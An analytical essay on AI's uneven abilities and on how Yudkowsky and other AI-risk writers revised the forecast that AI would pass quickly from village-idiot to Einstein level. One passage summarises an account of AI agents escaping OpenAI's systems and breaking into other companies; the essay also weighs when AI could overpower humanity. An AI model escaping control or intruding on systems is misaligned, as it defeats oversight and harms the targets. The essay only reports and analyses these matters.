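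The choice would matter less if one real ability lay behind all the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is such an ability, even in people. They argue that performance on IQ test puzzles at best correlates with some other abilities in humans, which is no reason to expect the same in a machine. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman feats with errors few people would make, sometimes within a single field.

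Yudkowsky's line assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. If it can't, nobody can say how wide the human range is on that line. The claim that the range is narrow could still be true or false of a single ability, such as chess or mathematics, but not of intelligence as a whole.

Yet people find single-number indexes of AI models useful because newer models often beat older ones on nearly every ability, and an index ranks such models reliably even if its weights are arbitrary. For example, GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so the weights affect only the size of its lead.

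The weights matter when each side leads at something. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first on its index, three points ahead of three tied models. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy the company had ever recorded on its test of factual knowledge, but it did worse than other leading models on hallucination, or making things up. The ranking would have been a poor guide for a buyer who mainly needed a model to admit when it didn't know something. The index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows that the company has retired many earlier tests, so scores from different versions don't mean the same thing.

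Language models differ far less from each other than they do from people. The philosophers' argument is therefore strongest against comparisons between machines and people, which is where the classical picture most needs a scale. It is much weaker against indexes that compare models, though the general factor in those indexes describes only systems built in similar ways. Including AlphaZero would have greatly weakened the correlations, because it was superhuman at chess but couldn't read.

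Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that one absurd error shows only a blind spot, just as one excellent IQ score shows only skill at IQ tests. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make an image program mistake one object for another, and critics have cited this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody counts that as proof that people lack general intelligence.

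### Would people look jagged to a machine?

Morris and colleagues concede that AI seems jagged only because its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. Their index takes people as the standard, so the average person has no jaggedness by definition. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were the standard and the units stayed the same, the average person would be 1.99 units below it in mathematics and 1.02 above it in puzzles. The person's J would be 1.50, the same as Gemini's when measured against people. Jaggedness therefore measures how much the shapes of two profiles differ, and it doesn't show that either is defective.

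Measuring AI against human abilities still makes sense for many purposes, because employers have divided work into jobs that suit the combinations of abilities people tend to have. A firm that hires someone to write legal briefs can assume that the new lawyer will also remember yesterday's meeting. Such assumptions are fairly safe because human abilities are sufficiently correlated. If scores are normally distributed and two tests have a correlation of 0.5, which is about average for tests of people, those at the 99th percentile on one test will on average be near the 88th on the other, and only about one in 36,000 of them will be in the bottom 1%. Such uneven abilities are therefore very rare in people but may be ordinary in AI. The consultants misjudged GPT-4 partly because they had never worked with colleagues whose abilities were so uneven.

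### The weakest skill a job needs

Whether a blind spot matters depends on the work. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, writes in *The Shape of AI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, that "a system is only as functional as its worst components". For example, a job might have four necessary steps, and an AI might get each of the first three right 99% of the time but the fourth only 20% of the time. If errors are independent, it completes the whole job correctly 19% of the time (0.99³ × 0.2). Making it perfect at the first three steps would raise this only to 20%, but improving the fourth to 90% instead would raise it to 87%.

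The arithmetic is the same as for Shockley's hurdles, and it explains why progress can seem to stall for years and then come suddenly. Mollick borrows a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that a single problem, a "reverse salient", often held back the growth of electrical systems. In Mollick's example, models could already summarize a book well, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google's image generator could produce legible text, a model could draw each slide as a picture, which made a whole kind of office work possible.

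A person can also take over the weak step. If someone does the fourth step in the example correctly 95% of the time, the job succeeds 92% of the time. Mollick describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence. The model screened over 146,000 citations and did in two days what would traditionally have taken about twelve work-years. It was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so an expert still had to handle the exceptions. Twelve work-years are 3,000 days at 250 working days a year, so even if the expert needed a full month, the reviews would take less than a hundredth of the usual time.

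Even if its weakest skill prevents full automation, a model can still save an enormous amount of labor. A weak skill also holds a model back only in jobs that need that skill, so Hendrycks and colleagues go too far when they compare a mind to an engine whose defective parts limit its power no matter how good the others are. A model doesn't need to remember last month to prove a theorem whose whole statement fits in its prompt, but poor long-term memory is a serious defect in an office, where a colleague may expect the model to know what the team decided in March.

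Morris and colleagues suspect that jagged AI will mostly work alongside people, who can fill in the gaps, while smoother AI may have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheap enough to replace people entirely. Skill isn't the only bottleneck, though, since a new drug still has to go through trials with patients, however quickly an AI finds it.

### Shrinking or moving

Jaggedness could shrink in two senses. The gap between a model's best and worst abilities could narrow, or the model could be worse than people at fewer tasks. The second can happen without the first. A model that goes from −2, 0 and 2 standard deviations from the human average on three tasks to 1, 4 and 7 has become more uneven, but it is no longer worse than the average person at any of them. Mollick attributes a similar view to the writer Tomas Pueyo, who argues that human ability is mostly fixed while AI's keeps growing,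 so AI will eventually be better than people even at the tasks it is relatively bad at.

GPT-5's abilities were more uneven than GPT-4's. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points, because reading and mathematics reached the maximum while memory storage stayed at zero. The increase would probably have been larger if scores were not capped at 10. But GPT-5 was closer than GPT-4 to an educated adult on seven of the ten abilities and no further away on the other three, so Pueyo's argument fits these two models well.

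AI models have overcome some individual weaknesses quickly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave basic mathematics as an example of a task that seems easy for a machine but was hard for some language models. Within about three years of their experiment, mathematics was AI's most impressive strength. Models also went from weak to strong at exploring games without instructions in a few months of 2026. Companies concentrate on the weaknesses that hold their products back, so conspicuous gaps close first. Current benchmarks can hide this progress because testers drop tasks that models have mastered, as Epoch AI does with its office tasks.

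The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain how far progress will carry over to fields where data is limited and performance is hard to assess. The judgment tasks in Epoch AI's office are of this kind. A better answer would require giving models from several years the same broad set of tests, with human scores for comparison and enough hard questions that no model or person gets a perfect score. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, have proposed ten mental faculties and a procedure for comparing AI with people on each. Many of the tests don't exist yet, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to create them.

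Morris and colleagues expect AI abilities to stay uneven but allow that this may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacked. It would have to retain what it learned, and lasting memory is the only ability on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Memory may therefore matter far more than its 10% weight in the total score.

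## How AI-risk writers revised the prediction

The writers who expected AI to pass quickly through the human range had two views to reconsider. The first was about the range itself, which AI had taken years or decades to cross in most fields. The second was about generality, because abilities had arrived separately and in a strange order. Scott Alexander changed his mind about the range in 2017 and about generality in 2022. Yudkowsky revised his views in roughly the reverse order, in 2023 and 2025, and his second concession started an argument about what he had originally predicted.

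### After GPT-3 and GPT-4

In a late 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked how far GPT-3's "shallow pattern-memorisation" abilities supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called them some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which seemed to him close to Christiano's. This was a small concession about method, since GPT-3 was largely a bigger version of GPT-2 and Christiano expected AI to advance through steady improvements of that sort. Ngo also mentioned that Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to directly explain his model of the difference between chimps and humans. Much of Yudkowsky's forecast rested on that difference, so critics had to judge the forecast without all of the reasoning behind it.

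Alexander had less to reconsider about the human range, because Grace's record of slow crossings had already convinced him. In 2022, before GPT-4 came out, he wrote that almost nobody had predicted how much narrow AI would achieve. He had no idea where language models would end up, even if they were not a step towards humanlike general intelligence, and he didn't rule out that they would write novels or replace people in every job. His *Superintelligence FAQ* had assumed that a general enough intellect would pick up particular skills such as persuasion. Six years later he was considering that machines might learn most of the skills without having a general intellect.

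Yudkowsky made a clearer admission in response to GPT-4. In an April 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI was already "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had visualized. He traced the mistake to the order in which abilities arrive, because he had found it much easier to picture the end, when a machine has every ability, than a middle stage when it has only some. He added that in 2012 he would not have picked language models as the way forward.

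The revision mainly concerned generality, though it also affects how long AI would take to cross the human range. If all abilities depended on one general ability, a machine would gain most of them together and pass through that range quickly. If abilities come separately, AI can stay near the human level for years, far above it in some skills and below it in others. Yudkowsky overlooked this middle stage, and so did at least one reader, who wrote in 2023 that if someone had described a plan to build GPT, they would have expected it either to fail completely or to become superintelligent. They had not considered a system that worked but made silly mistakes.

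Christiano had less to revise. In 2018 he had predicted that very powerful AI would come years before incredibly powerful AI, and that the first kind might already make the economy grow by 50% a year. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The smooth growth of time horizons fits his general picture. Someone who reread part of his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky judged Christiano mildly ahead, because he had expected more revenue and investment before human-level AI and smoother progress in coding. But Christiano had been wrong about the chipmaker Nvidia and had lost the Olympiad bet, and Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident forecasts.

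Christiano's economic test has not been settled. If an AI became able to overpower humanity while the economy still looked ordinary, that would be a fast takeoff by his definition, even if benchmark scores had risen smoothly.

Bostrom was less exposed, because *Superintelligence* had not ruled out a takeoff lasting decades.

Hofstadter, who had objected to Yudkowsky's drawing in 2006, also changed his mind. He had strongly criticized GPT-2 and GPT-3, and people who doubted deep learning often cited him. In mid-2023 the writer Gwern Branwen publicized an interview in which Hofstadter took back much of this criticism and expressed worries about AI that he had voiced in private since at least 2014. His change of mind doesn't make his old objection wrong, because someone can place Einstein far to the right of the village idiot and still expect AI to reach Einstein's level soon if it is improving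 fast enough.

### Yudkowsky's concession in 2025

In late summer 2025, a user on X wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He didn't explain the idealism, but he may have meant a wish to believe that people's minds are nearly equal.

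He then said in his defense that his peers had rarely made a clear bet against him, but had made one on this question, the Olympiad bet, which he won. He added that the crossing had taken "less than 7% of the distance in AI's 75-year journey", and that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, started an online discussion about this reply. He had long considered the claim about the village idiot and Einstein the most obvious thing Yudkowsky and his colleagues had gotten very wrong, and as far as he knew they had never publicly addressed it. He wanted to know why Yudkowsky had made the mistake and how correcting it changed Yudkowsky's view of the rest of the problem. The explanation matters to others too because, as *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* points out, most people who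 form a view on AI risk are inclined to defer to others they respect.

Another participant, Adam Scholl, was confused by both the criticism and the concession. He had understood the 2008 essay to mean that one can infer little from familiar differences in intelligence about how large such differences can get, and he asked what recent evidence had changed that. Shlegeris replied that he had been sloppy. He had read Yudkowsky as admitting a mistake about how long or hard it would be to get from one level to the next, and he now thought this reading was unreasonable.

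Yudkowsky told Shlegeris not to take it back, because Shlegeris had understood him correctly. Yudkowsky wrote that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He had not thought that either of them was discussing how much room there is above Einstein.

### Whether the essay was only about the room above humans

Scholl was right about the text of *My Childhood Role Model*, which puts Einstein and the village idiot close together "in the space of *brain designs*" and gives no timetable. But Yudkowsky has confirmed that he also had an expectation about timing, and many readers inferred one from the drawing.

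In 2023 one of these writers tried to estimate when AI would reach Einstein's level. If GPT-2 was roughly at the level of a chimp and GPT-4 was somewhat above the village idiot, that first step took four years. The step from the village idiot to Einstein is far smaller in the drawing, so an AI at Einstein's level should have followed within about a year, by early 2024. If the proof of the local smoothing conjecture counts as Einstein's level in mathematics, the second step took three years and seven months, nearly as long as the first.

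The labels in this calculation are debatable. One commenter pointed out that any village idiot can steer a body through a complicated room, which GPT-4 could not do. The reader answered that this was like judging a dolphin by how well it climbs trees. Still, no plausible choice of labels makes the second step as small as it is in the drawing.

In Shlegeris's discussion, a former employee of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, recalled a much stronger expectation. They had understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI would take days, weeks or months to go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. Other participants supported this by citing Yudkowsky's old definition of "fast" and Alexander's one-month takeoff. The former employee thought that many predictions from people around MIRI made sense only on this assumption. That seems right, because if the dangerous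 period lasts a few weeks, nobody can study weaker systems first and governments have no time to react.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), written in September 2026, covers the year since Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (So8res) published their book of the same name. It describes agents that took over hours-long software tasks in 2025, a model with the hacking ability of a nation-state by March 2026, and agents that escaped from OpenAI's systems in May and broke into other companies in July. By this account, AI had been dangerous for months without being able to overpower humanity.

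If the essay was only about the room above humans, it would count against the essay if AI stopped improving near the best human level on tasks where better performance is still possible. This didn't happen in 2026. Chess programs were still getting stronger two decades after passing every human, and AI proved conjectures that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. The essay's claim about the room above humans therefore looks stronger than before. But Yudkowsky's critics had hardly disputed that claim, and it doesn't support any particular estimate of how long AI takes to cross the human range.

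The claim about designs has also held up, but it supports Grace's argument more than Yudkowsky's. One participant observed that Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 have much the same basic design and differ in tweaks. The participant compared them to the village idiot and Einstein, and suggested that a model with only 4 billion parameters might stand for the chimpanzee. The same participant thought Hanson would have been surprised in 2008 by how similar and unspecialized today's models are. But even when designs are similar, a company can take years to find the small changes in design, data and training that turn a worse model into a better one, as Grace argued with her rocket cars.

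Yudkowsky and his colleagues also make a narrower claim that doesn't mention the village idiot. In *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk that Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that in board games and in predicting protein structures, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. In Go, AI went in about a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

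That is accurate for Go but not for chess. The chess machine Deep Thought played at grandmaster level by about 1990, but IBM needed about six more years to develop its approach enough to challenge the world champion. Mathematics is closer to Go, since only fifteen months passed between Olympiad gold and the proof of the local smoothing conjecture. AI may therefore pass quickly through the top of the range in some fields even if it takes decades to cross the whole range.

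### Five years out of seventy-five

Seven percent of 75 years is five years and three months. Yudkowsky didn't say which events he was counting between. The 75 years probably begin in 1950, when Alan Turing published his proposal for testing whether machines can think. A crossing from the release of GPT-3 in May 2020 to the Olympiad gold medals in July 2025 would take five years and two months, or 6.9% of the total, which closely matches "less than 7%".

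These marks would be generous, because Olympiad contestants are still at school and the end mark is therefore far below Einstein. If, as Yudkowsky remarked, AI reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, the start would also move by four years. The table shows how other choices change the result, with AI's history always counted from 1950.

| Start | End | Time | Share of AI's history by then |
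|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 5 years 2 months | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 1 year 2 months | 1.6% |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Proof of the local smoothing conjecture, October 2026 | 6 years 5 months | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Proof of the local smoothing conjecture, October 2026 | 2 years 5 months | 3.2% |
| Beginner level in Go, before 1987 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, 2017 | Over 30 years | About 45% or more |
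| Beginner level in chess, 1957 | Rybka passes the best human rating, 2006 | 49 years | 88% |

In mathematics, then, the share is small whichever marks one uses. One participant in the discussion went further and wrote that the curve would look almost vertical even if it took another ten years, with a slump in AI research and two theoretical breakthroughs. Another thought it was too early to call the drawing a mistake. This participant wrote that the best available model barely reasoned in December 2024, that two systems had won Olympiad gold eight months later, and that AI might match Einstein within a couple of years. That forecast did well for proving theorems, since the local smoothing proof came 22 months after December 2024.

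However, a share of time equals a share of distance only if AI has always progressed at the same speed. If progress in the last five years was ten times as fast as in the seventy before, the last five years cover 5 × 10 = 50 units of distance and the earlier ones 70, so the human range makes up 50/120, or about 42%, of the total distance. Some correction of this kind is necessary because companies put far more money and computing power into AI in the 2020s than anyone had before, though nobody knows how large the correction should be. So although the crossing took only 7% of the field's history, that doesn't establish that the human range is narrow.

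It is also a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's original "weeks or hours". The former MIRI employee agreed that ten years is short on a cosmic scale but said the old forecasts depended on a far shorter time.

A crossing would refute even the weaker claim only if it took up a large part of AI's history. The crossings in chess and Go both did. Yudkowsky could reply that these are narrow skills and that his drawing was about general intelligence, but then Olympiad gold is also a poor end mark, because it tests a single skill.

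AI is still crossing the human range in general ability. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts the probability of such an explosion at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If AI reached the bottom of the human range in 2024, as Yudkowsky suggested, and superintelligence arrives in 2027, the crossing will take three years, or about 4% of AI's history by then. If the crossing instead ends with full automation in 2040, it will take sixteen years, or about 18%.

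### Knowledge in place of intelligence

One participant thought the drawing was technically correct but had led people to the wrong conclusions. On this view, small differences between brains could still separate idiots from geniuses. Performance, however, depends on at least two things, intelligence and knowledge, and a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Language models are only moderately intelligent, but they know an enormous amount, including many procedures for solving problems. Adding knowledge improves performance less than adding intelligence does, so AI crosses the human range slowly when developers mostly add knowledge.

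An invented formula shows how this would work:

performance = intelligence × knowledge^(1/4)

Doubling intelligence doubles performance, but doubling performance through knowledge alone takes sixteen times as much knowledge, because performance grows with the fourth root of knowledge (16^(1/4) = 2). An AI whose knowledge quadruples every year would take two years to double its performance, but would do so immediately if its designers found a way to double its intelligence.

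This explanation is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim about brains but not with his forecast for the machines people built. It also requires a way to measure intelligence separately from knowledge. The participant suggested sample efficiency, which is how much data a learner needs to master a concept or reach a given level. People are still far ahead by that measure when the count includes all of a model's training data.

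Another participant doubted that intelligence and knowledge can be separated. In experiments, human infants surpass chimpanzees mainly at copying others and understanding their intentions, not at general problem-solving. People also find it hard to transfer a skill to a distant field, and brilliant scientists often have foolish opinions outside their fields. These observations fit better with a mind that has accumulated many learned procedures than with one that has a single core of general intelligence. A third participant answered that infants may copy an action to play it through in their own minds and extract less obvious concepts from it, which would make imitation itself a sign of intelligence.

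The exchange then turned to games, where a person who plays 1,000 games of chess or Go improves much more than an AI that plays 1,000. This suggests that the AI lacks something. One answer was that developers had never seriously tried to make AIs learn from fewer games, because an AI can easily generate more by playing against itself. Another was that the networks are small. By very rough estimates, game-playing networks are about a hundred times smaller than language models and 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the human brain, and larger networks generally learn more from the same data. A fair comparison would need a much larger game-playing network, so the poor results of small ones are weak evidence of what the method could do.

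The explanation would be hard to defend if a model needed no more experience than a person does to master a truly unfamiliar task. GPT-6 Astra came close to doing this with ARC-AGI-3's games, unless it had trained on many similar ones.

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to interpret. No human knows the whole literature, and a model that does can notice that a method from one area fits a problem in another. Claude's decisive idea for the Riemann hypothesis, for example, was borrowed from a related problem. Such a proof could come from extraordinary knowledge combined with ordinary intelligence, even though human experts with access to the same literature did not find it first.

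Office research supports the explanation more clearly. GPT-6 Astra had read far more about experiments than any employee of Epoch AI, yet it mistook its own empty runs for a finding. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, takes a similar view of work in general. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he thinks it naive to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. But he doesn't regard the gap as permanent, since he expects superintelligence by 2030.

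The 2026 results weakened this defense, but it is still plausible. Its supporters now need to say in advance which feats would require intelligence, because otherwise they can attribute every new success to knowledge.

### Models that imitate people

Thane Ruthenis, another participant, argued that the way language models learn slows their progress near human level, even if the distance from a dull mind to a brilliant one is small. In pretraining they imitate human text, which takes them very quickly from random output to roughly human level. Going further is harder because developers can copy ordinary people's text from the internet but have no comparable supply of text by geniuses. He considered reinforcement learning a poor substitute because it uses computing power less efficiently and produces abilities that are less general.

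On this account, Yudkowsky's mistake was not foreseeing that capable AI would come from imitation. Ruthenis called this mistake fairly minor and still expected the drawing to prove accurate once somebody built a system that learns and thinks as people do.

This defense can't be combined with the argument about 7%. AI could have crossed the human range in five years only if language models were on Yudkowsky's line. If the drawing applies only to a different kind of system, the crossing hasn't started, and neither the five years nor the Olympiad bet is evidence about it.

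Ryan Greenblatt replied that there is no slowdown in the data. He said measures such as METR's time horizon had risen smoothly through GPT-4, when developers were rapidly scaling up pretraining, and somewhat faster afterwards. METR's later figures strengthen his point. They imply that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, every six from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and every three from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, though METR changed its tasks during that time.

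Ruthenis answered that this was the wrong comparison. Within a single training run, a model goes from nothing to roughly human level in months, and the developer only has to supply computing power. Each later advance needs new research by people. The old picture of takeoff assumed that one process would continue from nothing through the human level to superintelligence without changing pace. Greenblatt granted that pretraining had recently brought lower returns but maintained that performance still rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power developers use well.

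Another participant noted that they may have agreed about the facts but looked at different spans of time. How fast progress looks also depends on the scale. The step from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to Opus 4.6's was larger in hours than all the progress before it, but on METR's logarithmic chart it was a little over one doubling.

Greenblatt has the stronger argument about measured progress. But METR's long series covers only tasks that a program can score, and progress could still be slowing on other tasks. In a related discussion, one commenter said that pretraining gives models a fallback level of ability in every subject, and reinforcement learning then raises their ability in particular topics. The commenter thought powerful AI could still be ten to twenty years away, despite the current pace, if models can't learn to fill the remaining gaps themselves.

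Judgment tasks are therefore the test of this defense. It would fail if models improved at them as quickly as at mathematics and code, and went on to surpass the best experts. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees, but Claude's average by that measure rose and doesn't appear to be leveling off.

Results in mathematics rule out the simplest version of the argument, that a system trained on human text can't go beyond human ability. No text contained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture for a model to copy. A more careful version is consistent with this result, because the model had also practiced on problems whose answers a program could check. It is still unclear how far the gains from that practice extend. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in the summer that mathematics was still unsolved and that Astra "isn’t building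 new branches of mathematics". Building new branches is another task that requires judgment, since it involves choosing which new theories are worth having.

There was already a hint in 2023 that models might get past imitation without outside checks. One reader argued that developers couldn't teach GPT with its own output because language, unlike chess, has no rules for telling good moves from nonsense. Another pointed to OpenAI's report on GPT-4. OpenAI had asked GPT-4 to list the invented facts in its answers and rewrite them, then used the results for further training. This works only for mistakes a model can recognize. In November 2026, the models in Epoch AI's test still preferred their own research output to better human work.

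The prediction that another kind of system will fit the drawing of a narrow human range is harder to test, because nobody has built a system that all sides accept as the right kind. The best example in its favor is AlphaZero, which passed the best players within hours without imitating human play. But AlphaZero had exact rules and an unlimited supply of games.

The comparison between chimps and humans may also be a poor guide to such a system. One reader argued that a program's results depend on the parts of a task it handles best when it is far below human level, and on the parts it handles worst when it is near or above that level. Chess programs spotted short tactics better than any human long before they could beat the world champion. Chimps and humans probably share most of their weak points, so evolution could get from one to the other without first fixing many unfamiliar weaknesses.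 By this reasoning, a machine built more like a human brain would be more likely to cross the human range quickly than one built very differently. Ruthenis's prediction would fail if researchers built a machine that learned from as little experience as a person does, and it then performed at the level of an ordinary employee for years before matching the best experts.
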